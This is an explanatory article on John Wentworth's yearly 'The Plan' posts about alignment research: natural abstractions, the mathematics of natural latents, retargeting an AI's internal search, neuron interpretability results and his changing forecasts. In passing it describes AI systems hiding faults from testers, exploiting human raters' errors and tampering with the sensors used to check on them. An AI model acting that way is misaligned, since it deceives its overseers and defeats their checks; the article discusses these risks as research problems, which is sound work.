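# John Wentworth's "The Plan": yearly public statements of an alignment research strategy

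## What does The Plan propose, and why does it begin with abstraction?

"The Plan" is a series of yearly posts in which the independent researcher John Wentworth sets out how he hopes people will solve AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. He publishes them on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI risk. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least human-level ability across most mental tasks. He thinks an unaligned AGI could kill everyone, so the plan has to work before one arrives.

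Five posts have appeared so far:

- *The Plan*, in December 2021, a question-and-answer piece about his research priorities.
- *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), around the start of December 2022, in which he stops committing to one goal for the AI.
- *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), on 29 December 2023, which argues the whole case again from the beginning.
- *The Plan − 2024 Update*, on 31 December 2024, an update to the 2023 version.
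- *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), on 31 December 2025, mostly about the problems that remain open.

The later posts describe joint work with his collaborator David Lorell.

The 2021 plan had two serious steps, followed by an ellipsis and a joking "profit!" Step one was to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency", where agency is whatever makes a system have goals and act on them. Wentworth's examples are basic questions. Is an E. coli bacterium an agent, and does it have a model of the world? What sort of mathematical object are human values? Does a trained neural network contain smaller agents, and what do they want? Step two was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them.

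By 2023 the steps had changed:

1. Understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. (Interpretability is research that works out what the internal parts of a neural network represent and do.)
2. Look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, the thing that developers will point the AI at.
3. Retarget the search: find the general problem-solving process inside the AI and give it that target, written in the AI's own concepts.

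Wentworth offers this as one typical way for things to go well, but expects reality to deviate from it. He therefore works on what he calls robust bottlenecks, subproblems that block many routes to the goal. His main candidate for such a bottleneck is abstraction.

### Why abstraction

A natural abstraction is a high-level concept, such as "tree" or "temperature", that many different minds in the same environment would come to use. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer soon loses all useful information about the motion except the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The collisions cause this loss, so the design of the observer's mind hardly matters. Even a superintelligence with very slightly imperfect measurements ends up with the same three quantities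 as a physics student.

If many concepts work this way, humans and AIs will share many of them, and someone could build a translator between the two. But a gas is about the easiest case, because we already know the conserved quantities from physics. "Tree" is harder, and "human values" is much harder.

Wentworth keeps running into abstraction because people care about high-level things. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. To put that wish into an AI, a programmer needs a way to get from a concept in a person's head to the object in the world. The theory of agents has the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants a program that scans a physics simulation and finds anything that copies itself, as a bacterium does. Wentworth thinks 80% of the work is defining what makes one thing a copy of another.

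In 2021 Wentworth wanted a "thermometer of abstraction" that would measure the abstractions in a trained network or a simulated environment, much as the thermometer gave researchers studying heat something to measure. The 2023 version adds a theorem he hopes to prove, which would justify such a device. One line of research is meant to identify which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, and another to identify which structures inside a trained system are its natural units of representation. The theorem would show that, under training, these units come to match the natural abstractions in the environment.

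### From human values to an open target

Wentworth originally aimed for ambitious value learning because, he said, it was the best-case outcome. In 2022 he kept it as a long-term aim but no longer assumed it was the right target for the first superhuman AI. Other possible targets included an AI that follows instructions as people mean them, an AI that imitates humans, and a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and helps its operators fix its mistakes.

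He had mostly ignored corrigibility until then. The published lists of requirements looked to him like a grab bag of tricks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment theory, had tried to formalize the idea and found it incompatible with expected utility maximization, the standard model of a rational agent. He also expected to get much of the benefit without separate work, because humans want their AI to accept correction, so an AI with human values would presumably accept it.

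In conversation with Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, reversed that last argument. If humans value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to specify human values must also solve the mathematics of corrigibility. Wentworth says this is what he took from the discussion, and that Yudkowsky may have meant something else. Wentworth therefore went back to MIRI's old results, but they didn't impress him, because people had tried a few hacks that failed. He also found an older argument of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that knows it makes mistakes would want any AI it builds to tolerate correction, and so would aliens in the same position. Because such different minds would all reach this idea, it is a good candidate for a natural abstraction.

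Wentworth concluded only that corrigibility might be a coherent concept, and he did not make it the new target. He regarded which targets an AI's internal language can naturally express as an empirical question. His daily research stayed the same, since every candidate on the list needs a theory of abstraction. The drawback of this flexibility is that the most consequential choice, what the AI should aim at, can't be settled until the interpretability works.

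### Theory before iteration

Most technology improves because people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued in *The Plan* that this only works for people who can tell whether a step brought them closer to the goal. A company can run many experiments on its website and stay unprofitable if it measures the wrong thing. Engineers who keep extending the range of gliders will never reach the Moon. Glider range is easy to measure and improves with effort, and an engineer who knew nothing about orbits couldn't tell that it was the wrong thing to measure. Wentworth grants that researchers can invent measures of alignment, but he doesn't expect progress on those measures to produce an aligned AGI.

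Two years later, Wentworth added an argument about where extra effort makes a difference. Companies will fix the problems that ordinary iteration can solve anyway, so the dangerous problems are those that iteration misses. An AI might hide its faults, or its abilities might jump so fast that tests on earlier versions are of little use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make this worse, because it rewards a model for answers that human raters like and does not penalize faults they cannot see. If ten rounds of testing have missed a problem, Wentworth expects the eleventh to miss it too.

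Wentworth takes structural engineering as a model to follow. Someone in 1600 who wanted to build a mile-high tower would have got there sooner by experimenting on materials and beams and developing a theory of how loads combine than by stacking stones ever higher. Wentworth wants the same kind of understanding of neural networks. A researcher who knew why training produces modules could work out what a really new network design would do. Training many networks, measuring how modular each one is and fitting a curve to the results would probably fail on the first such design.

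Wentworth wants experiments as well as theory. He notes that failed attempts to build amplifiers drove the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he expects most of the effort to go into the theory-practice gap, the work between having a theory and making it function on real systems. But in the semiconductor example practice led theory, which somewhat weakens his case for starting with theory. Software weakens it too. He thinks AI resembles software, and he admits that software rarely works the first time, yet programmers manage because they see most of their bugs and survive them. The argument for theory first therefore depends heavily on the premise that some alignment failures will be invisible or irreversible, and a reader who expects clear warnings and second chances can reasonably reject it.

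Wentworth thinks that handing the research to AI would not remove the need for human understanding. He compares people who would do this to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. The obstacle in the sketch is the client's request, not the expert's skill. In the 2025 update, he still expects the limit to be humans' ability to tell real progress from "slop".

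### Choosing an ontology or discovering one

Wentworth's argument about abstraction is most concrete when he applies it to interpretability. In the 2023 version of The Plan, he starts with ROME, an existing technique in which a researcher looks for simple components of a network's weights or activations that seem to match a human concept, then edits them. Wentworth objects that the technique isn't robust and that the components always turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that each one represents several unrelated things.

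Wentworth thinks polysemanticity is a symptom of a bad ontology, or way of dividing a subject into units, though many researchers took it for a fact about neural networks. Researchers had declared that neurons, or directions in the space of a network's activations, were the units of meaning, mainly because those are easy to measure. He sums up the mistake with the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology." He compares it to a manager who splits a project between a rock-pile team and a widget-testing team and has them coordinate only on office space. The widget testers then plan to get rid of all the rocks, which fits the space budget. The problem determines which divisions work, so researchers have to find them by studying it.

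He also rejects the idea that neural networks are too complicated for clean units. Biology looked similarly hopeless, because random mutations can easily connect almost any regulatory gene to any other. Yet real gene networks look nothing like random graphs and contain a lot of structure that people can understand.

The units he wants may be approximate, but the approximation has to hold everywhere. Suppose engineers ensure that a device's stray radio signal has zero correlation with its secret internal signals. A clever attacker can still recover the secrets from subtler statistics. If the engineers instead ensured zero mutual information, a stricter measure that covers every kind of statistical dependence, the attacker could learn nothing about the secrets from the radio signal.

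Neurons were one of his examples of a badly chosen unit, but in 2026 they began to look much better. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October by Nick Cammarata, argued that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped find some of the classic evidence for polysemanticity. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news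 digest summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what each neuron adds to the model's answer in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

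These results count against Wentworth's example but support his general outlook. Neurons seem to be much closer to natural units than he allowed. However, he had also predicted that polysemanticity would largely disappear once researchers stopped imposing their own categories, and that is roughly what happened when they replaced the human categories "cat" and "car" with the V that the network was using.

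*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, this time tested whether neurons are the right units instead of simply declaring that they are. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

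Several of Wentworth's questions are still open. Both Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on what one counts as a single concept, and Wentworth wants a principled way to count concepts. The neuron labels are also English phrases, and in the 2022 update he called it nearly useless to translate a network's internals into a string of words with no mathematical structure behind it. That seems too harsh for descriptions that predict so well, but accuracy on ordinary text is closer to the zero-correlation test than to the zero-information one. It does not show that a label would remain reliable if a powerful AI were optimizing for whatever the label picks out.

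Model size is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions nearly as good. As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, but the number rises. In the Gemma 3 family, that number goes from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher might understand each of those neurons and still not understand what they do together.

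Wentworth's complaint about directions has held up better. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single direction that produces four different behaviors in a language model, depending on how strongly it is added to the model's activations. Hewitt invites anyone who objects that such a direction is artificial to give a formal, defensible definition of "natural". Wentworth has spent years looking for such a definition.

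### Retargeting the search

If researchers learn to read an AI's concepts, the last step is to install one of them as the AI's goal. Wentworth prefers this to training with rewards because human raters make systematic errors. A model that learns to predict their ratings also learns their errors, and a capable AI that pursues high ratings will seek out the cases where the raters are wrong. Editing the goal directly would bypass the raters, but it requires the AI to contain a general-purpose search, a process that accepts a goal and finds ways to reach it. Wentworth treats that as an assumption.

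People can already change a model's behavior by intervening on its internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that steering open models through their neurons works about as well as trained methods do. Replacing an AI's long-term goals is a far bigger change, and readers of the 2025 update doubted that anyone could do it.

One commenter accepted natural abstractions except for concepts that depend on how a mind is built. Love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but much less so for an AI. How human values develop as people learn and reflect may also depend on the brain's architecture, so an AI that started with the right concepts could still develop them in ways no human would. The commenter thought developers would need an indirect target, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had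 thought for longer, and doubted that an AI would hold this as a simple concept.

The first half of the objection seems weaker than the second. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of love and jokes, so they almost certainly represent both in some form. That is little evidence of how an AI's values would develop later. Another reader noted that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to contain the right concepts but no easier to point at them. Wentworth hasn't settled on a target, which partly answers the objection, because he could choose corrigibility if human values proved impossible to express. The commenter complained that he needs to think much more concretely about which goal he wants.

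Another commenter objected to the edit itself, arguing that values are spread messily across a mind, in its habits, drives, principles and social ties, with no single place that holds the goal. On this view, changing them precisely would be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter asked what it would take to edit a person so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and destroy all intelligent life there. That goal is simpler than human values, yet no small change to a brain seems likely to produce it.

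The best reply came from a reader who pointed out that people can plan for goals they do not hold almost as well as for their own. Over short periods, then, the ability to plan is nearly independent of the planner's goals. Problem-solving in general seems to need this, since anyone who breaks a problem into parts keeps applying the same planning ability to new subgoals. Someone who could intervene in that process might be able to redirect it.

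The objector agreed that, with enough neuroscience, it might be possible to make a person work on a chosen math problem for ten minutes, but doubted that this would extend to fifty years. A clever person alone on an island with plenty of supplies, edited to work on one hard problem in number theory, would eventually wonder why they were doing it. An edit that stopped them from wondering would probably damage the open-ended curiosity that the mathematics requires. False memories of a promised reward might keep them going, but mostly in cases where a real reward would have worked just as well.

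After a few hours of trying such schemes, the objector had become somewhat more optimistic, at least about well-defined research problems and about making repeated edits over the years. Giving an AI human values still seemed harder than the island case, because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI changed afterward.

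## What has the research under the plan produced?

The main result so far is mathematics about when two minds can translate between their different internal concepts. Wentworth's attempts to turn it into working tools have mostly failed.

The mathematics grew out of examples like the gas in a box, where chaos wipes out information about all but a few quantities. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalizes part of this, stating that information that travels a long way in time or space must be approximately conserved. His early theorems worked poorly when their conditions held only approximately, as is usually the case in real systems. At the end of 2023 he and Lorell published a better framework in *Natural Latents: The Math*, followed two years later by a cleaner version in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

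### What makes a latent natural

A latent variable, or latent, is something that a model uses to explain data but that nobody observes directly. Take two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant chunks of gas. A latent is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent.

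Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one chunk no longer helps you predict the motion in the other. The color of a bicycle in a photograph meets only the redundancy condition. Any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals it, but the patches also share other things, such as the lighting.

Now suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Bob's latent L satisfies mediation. Alice's latent M can be read from either X₁ or X₂. Then M must be a function of L, and the proof takes one line:

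H(M | L) = I(M; M | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) = 0

H(M | L) is the uncertainty about M, in bits, that remains for someone who knows L. I(X₁; X₂ | L) is the information that X₁ and X₂ share given L. M can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is part of what they share, and H(M | L) can't exceed I(X₁; X₂ | L). Mediation makes I(X₁; X₂ | L) zero, so anyone who knows L can work out M.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a latent satisfying mediation comes with the guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice's latent has to be readable from X₁ alone, and by the same argument from X₂ alone. If both of them use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

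The approximate version allows the conditions to fail slightly. If L leaves unexplained ε₁ bits of the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about M, then H(M | L) is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂, so a nearly natural latent is also nearly translatable.

### An example with two coins

Someone picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. They flip the chosen coin in two batches of 100 flips, X₁ and X₂. The latent is the coin's bias.

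Mediation holds exactly, because once you know which coin it is, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. Redundancy holds almost exactly. The 30% coin gives more heads than tails in about 9 batches per million and a tie in about 13 per million, so the majority fails to identify the coin about once in 45,000 batches. The exact count of heads leaves an average of about 0.00006 bits of uncertainty about the coin, down from 1 bit. By the theorem, any other latent that fully explains the link between the batches must leave at most about 0.00013 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

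If each batch had only 10 flips, the majority would fail about 15% of the time, and the bias would be a much worse natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case, in which the bias can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. A batch's median is essentially its majority result, and the two batches usually have the same one unless the bias is close to one half. Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

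The guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data and agree on how to divide it into X₁ and X₂. The theorem also doesn't show that a natural latent exists. The paper's examples are gases, coins, dice and simple random processes, which are much simpler than concepts like "tree", let alone "human values".

### Attempts to use the theory

The earliest tests came before natural latents. In 2022 Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this basically didn't work. Wentworth also looked for "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network, which he wrote in *The Plan − 2022 Update* worked "quite well". He later explained that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that he had only wanted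 to move anything at all in a natural way.

From late 2023 he and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor. They took a standard image-generating network and tried to edit natural latents inside it. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could make edits such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest and hackiest method at every step, hoping to learn something even if it failed. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that *The Plan − 2024 Update* calls the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth thought the results were about as good as those on the digits, but he had aimed much higher this time.

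I think this failure is only weak evidence against the theory, because crude shortcuts could have made the editor fail even if the theory is right. But the theory still hasn't passed a demanding practical test.

Next, the pair spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. People who simulate a fluid at several scales usually have to choose by hand which summary quantities to track at each scale. Ideally, natural latents would supply these quantities automatically, and Wentworth hoped that a simulator built this way would make existing ones obsolete. By the end of 2024, the project had produced nothing notable.

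One commenter asked why Wentworth didn't work with artificial life or computational biology, which already study how theory applies to living systems. Wentworth agreed that systems biology is one of the main fields where his tools should apply, but he didn't think these fields had done much to connect theory with practice.

### Images or text?

Both network experiments used image generators, although most interpretability researchers study language models. Wentworth thinks the field's focus on language models is a mistake. He wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network learns, and text is already a high-level human description of that world. If he finds a pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" in a language model, he still has to work out how it relates to actual humans and dogs. With an image generator, he has to start with simpler patterns, so by the time he reaches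 dogs, he will know a lot about the patterns that make them up. He can also learn more directly from the network where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

Some commenters thought he had this backwards, because an image is a messy grid of pixels that shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle, whereas text comes with much of the useful processing already done. Wentworth replied that this processing is one of the main things he wants to understand.

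Another commenter accepted that images might suit Wentworth's own question but thought the rest of the field had different ones, such as why networks become modular, how they correct internal errors and what their training methods can't learn. The commenter said the answers were probably much the same for text and images. Wentworth replied that these questions are all about the inside of the network, and that the field is still far from connecting the inside to the world outside.

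Readers also disagreed about whether using larger models helps. One had heard that more techniques work on larger and smarter language models, but another guessed, with low confidence, that larger models are harder to interpret. A third compared the problem to designing climbing equipment, which should be tested on large cliffs if those are the ones that matter, even if you never reach the top.

Images seem a sensible choice for testing a theory about physical objects, but I find the argument for them less convincing as advice to the whole field. The plan ends with someone finding a concept such as corrigibility inside an advanced AI, and corrigibility is much easier to find in text than in photographs. The encouraging neuron results of 2026 also came from language models.

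### Criticism of the theory

Some of the most detailed criticism came before natural latents. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved several of Wentworth's results and criticized the research's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth basically agreed. He said he had been overexcited about one claim, and that intuitions from physics had led him to expect that a few numbers would usually be enough to describe what distant parts of a system share. He now thought this was arguably false in general.

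The critics also worried that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, and that the theorems left out how a mind encodes its abstractions. Natural latents improved how the mathematics handles approximation, but they didn't solve the encoding problem, which is still on his list of open questions.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed some of the same early work. He had challenged one of Wentworth's technical claims in conversation. It took him several attempts to get the point across, but Wentworth then seemed to change his mind on the spot. Soares suspected that Wentworth's other technical claims about natural abstractions had similar problems, but he hadn't worked out those problems as clearly.

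Wentworth and Lorell themselves found a more precise difficulty, which they published in 2024 as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. It concerns agents who only roughly agree. Suppose Alice and Bob are watching a communication line that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the line works and that its output matches the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰).

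For Alice, the million-bit message is a natural latent. For Bob, the input and output have almost nothing in common, so an empty latent is enough. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The two sets of predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure (KL divergence), yet the latents differ by a million bits.

Several readers doubted this was a flaw. One decisive experiment can rightly lead a scientist to replace a whole set of concepts, even if the result takes only a few bits to write down. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses in mind, with separate concepts for each, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture.

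Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial repair, another way to construct the latents so that Alice and Bob would roughly agree on what each value of a latent implies about the data. In July 2024 they proved that this works in general, but the guarantee gets weaker as the number of variables grows. A reply in the LessWrong comments on the 2025 paper still conceded that the theorems aren't always robust to rough agreement. The exception is a version for Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that consider every computable hypothesis.

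Alice and Bob's disagreement is extreme, so we may learn little from the example about two people or two similar AIs. I think it is more relevant to the plan's hardest case, a superhuman AI that will predict many things much better than we do. The basic theorem only covers the parts of the world where the AI's predictions match ours.

The broadest complaint came from a reader of the 2025 update, who accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a very general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers. The reader thought this made the theory "overly simplistic and probably basically useless". For example, it seemed to lump a particular object, such as one rigid body, together with a category, such as "tree". A second reader agreed and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy.

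Wentworth and Lorell's natural latent conditions can sometimes make finer distinctions, such as splitting a description of a circuit into separate wires and transistors or picking out clusters of similar things. That partly answers the point about "tree", but someone still needs to show that the theory can recover a good range of ordinary concepts from real data.

### Working from the world and from the mind

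Wentworth and Lorell call their research on the environment "territory-first" and their research on trained systems "mind-first". The territory-first research produced the Telephone Theorem and natural latents. A mind-first researcher would train different network designs on images or video of the real world, see which internal structures keep appearing, and look for laws governing how patterns in the data get into the network.

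On the territory side, natural latents identify which information a high-level description needs, but not how to write that information down. For example, they may show that voltage belongs in a circuit law without giving the law. They also don't give an efficient way to fill in realistic low-level details from a high-level summary.

Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical descriptions, from circuit diagrams to charts of software dependencies, consist of boxes joined by lines. One commenter thought the reason was that people only draw diagrams they can follow. Nobody diagrams why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows for anyone to understand. If that is right, some abstractions look natural only because they are simple enough for people to understand, and an AI might have no use for them.

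The mind-first line of research is further behind. Wentworth expects it to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. Another commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real training moves step by step through nearby ones. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, training will practically never find it. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the training time grows exponentially with the size of the largest chunk rather than with the total number of parts.

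This makes it harder to prove the theorem that Wentworth hopes will join the two lines, because the theorem would have to deal with abstractions that are present in the environment but hard to reach through training. The 2025 update describes no proof or near-proof.

For now, the argument that systems will converge on natural latents is informal. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains everything two pieces of data share, so a system with limited room to pass on information has a reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that can be read from either piece alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show that a particular training method will produce convergence.

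### Results from 2026

In 2026 Wentworth and Lorell fixed a serious gap in the theory. They had been using two definitions of a natural latent. The strict, "deterministic" one is the definition above. The looser, "stochastic" one lets a latent contain irrelevant random noise and is easier to test for in data. They wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent approximately exists, a deterministic one does too.

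Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof and published their own in 2025. Commenters then found a counterexample to one step, in which the error could grow without limit. At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They acknowledged in an update to the LessWrong version of the 2025 paper that the problem was open again. They published a new proof on 11 August 2026, according to the list of later posts under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A researcher who finds the looser kind of latent in real data can now infer that a strict one also exists.

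Another series of posts in 2026 worked out how good an approximate natural latent can be. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects natural latents to 1970s results in information theory and shows how fragile exact ones are. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a copy of the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If Bob's copy is replaced with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the two copies still share about 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything that both Alice and Bob can read off with certainty, so no exact natural latent exists.

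The author illustrates the problem with two cameras in a room with an elephant, where Alice's camera shows its front and Bob's shows its back. Each picture reveals a lot about the other but is compatible with many versions of it. So Alice and Bob can't each calculate something informative from their own picture and be certain their answers will match.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives the exact tradeoff between errors in mediation and redundancy for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. If X₁ and X₂ are almost identical and the latent must explain everything they share, knowing either one still leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about the latent. As the variables become more alike, the information they share grows without limit, so half a bit becomes a smaller fraction of it.

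The result for data with many dimensions is more awkward for Wentworth. According to *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026), the best approximate latent keeps the strongly correlated dimensions and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely, and the allowed error determines how many it keeps. Two minds that tolerate different amounts of error could therefore form concepts with different numbers of dimensions, even if they lived in the same world and made the same predictions.

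## How did his stated probabilities and timelines change?

In December 2021 Wentworth gave The Plan a better than 50% chance of working in time. Three years later he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. His central guess for when AGI will arrive hardly changed over those years, but he lost confidence in the rest of the alignment field, which he had expected to do much of the work.

His forecasts cover the chance of success, how long the plan will take, and the time until AGI. The calendar years in the table are counted from the end of the year each post appeared.

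| Post | Chance of success | Time the plan needs | Time until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than 50% that the plan works in time | A paradigm in about 5 years (end of 2026); no total stated | Median 10–15 years (2031–2036) |
| 2022 | Slightly more optimistic; no figure stated | 8 years from 2021 (end of 2029) | 9–14 years left (2031–2036); in the comments, 20–30% on about 5 years (around 2027) |
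| 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2024 | Below 50% for a good outcome | No date stated; needs 3–4 times the productivity | About 10 years (around 2034) if the excitement about reasoning models is overblown; if not, 2–3 years to self-improving AI (end of 2026 to end of 2027) |
| 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The 2021 figure is his probability that the plan will succeed, while the 2024 figure is his probability of a good outcome by any route, which should be at least as high. His confidence in the plan may therefore have fallen by more than the difference between the two figures.

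*The Plan − 2023 Version* gives one probability, about 10% for "alignment by default", repeated from an earlier essay. This is the chance that developers align AI without Wentworth's theory, by rewarding good behavior and fixing problems as they appear.

### Why he was optimistic

Wentworth expected to make faster progress than MIRI, which had worked on the theory of agents for years and moved slowly. *The Plan* argued that MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions because it mostly wanted to design an AI with guaranteed properties. For example, MIRI modeled agents that copy themselves as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth would treat the same problem as a first model of evolution, add small copying errors and compare the results with real organisms. He thought a general theory of agents would be easier to find, since biology, economics and machine learning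 all supply data.

He also expected alignment to develop a paradigm (a shared set of questions, tools and standards) within about five years. Much of his optimism depended on this, because he expected progress to speed up once researchers could test their ideas properly. He based the five-year estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling.

A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that he had privately expected the whole plan to take eight years. About three would go to the core theory and five to making it work in practice, with some overlap. He thought he was on course or slightly ahead. His public estimate of "better than 50%" was more cautious, to allow for bad surprises.

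In the comments, Wentworth put 20–30% on AGI in about five years, mostly through a new breakthrough in deep learning. He thought the field was about one breakthrough short of human-level AI, and that it would have to be as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Because five years had passed since the transformer, he thought the next one might be imminent. But he expected it to be harder to find, and he didn't say why, to avoid helping anyone find it. He gave 5–10% to another route, in which someone wires many language models together and they become smarter by communicating with each other.

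These numbers implied a high success rate for a research program that had no working tools yet. If AGI came around 2027, the plan would still be two years from completion. Unless a rushed version worked, the plan would have to succeed in roughly 63–71% of the remaining cases to reach 50% overall.

### Losing faith in the field

In 2022 Wentworth thought the paradigm was already forming. He and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had separately arrived at roughly the same problem, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

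By December 2024, Wentworth called the hope of a paradigm "basically dead". His postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

He mainly blames selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly realizes she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and gets small, tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's results help humanity survive. After enough rounds of this, most people left in the field are working on easy problems. Companies add to the effect, because an executive who wants to race to AGI will adopt whichever expert's view of the risks is most compatible with racing.

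Wentworth also thinks that newcomers avoid the hard problems. For example, someone notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, sees no way to start on the problem, and finds a good excuse to return to easier work. In his experience, people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc do see ways to start. He complained that the field recruited mainly through student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates instead. He wanted to recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

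This was a reversal for him too. In 2022 he believed his version of MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, saved participants at least three years. Now he thought nothing could replace years of technical study.

The postmortem is weak because Wentworth assumes that researchers are working on easy problems instead of the right ones, and only explains how that happened. He leaves the argument about individual research programs to other posts, and he concedes that on his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob therefore fits equally well with a field that sensibly starts where it can make progress. One LessWrong reviewer thought this was often what was happening, and added that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the account of flinching insightful but thought people could also do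 great work by following their curiosity.

A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed to a cause Wentworth had left out. When MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Unlike flinching, this explains why this particular kind of theory lost its appeal.

Wentworth responded by planning to do more of the work himself. In 2024 he and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so he considered another gain of that size plausible, though not easy. He doesn't say in the 2025 update whether they have achieved it.

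### The forecasts that are due

Wentworth missed his first deadline within months. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, but this "basically didn't happen". He had said yes to nearly every conference and workshop, spent time training people, and gone back to theory after a few quick experiments.

Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would converge by the end of 2024, and by his own account it did not. This is only weak evidence against his forecasting, since he had thought convergence less likely than not.

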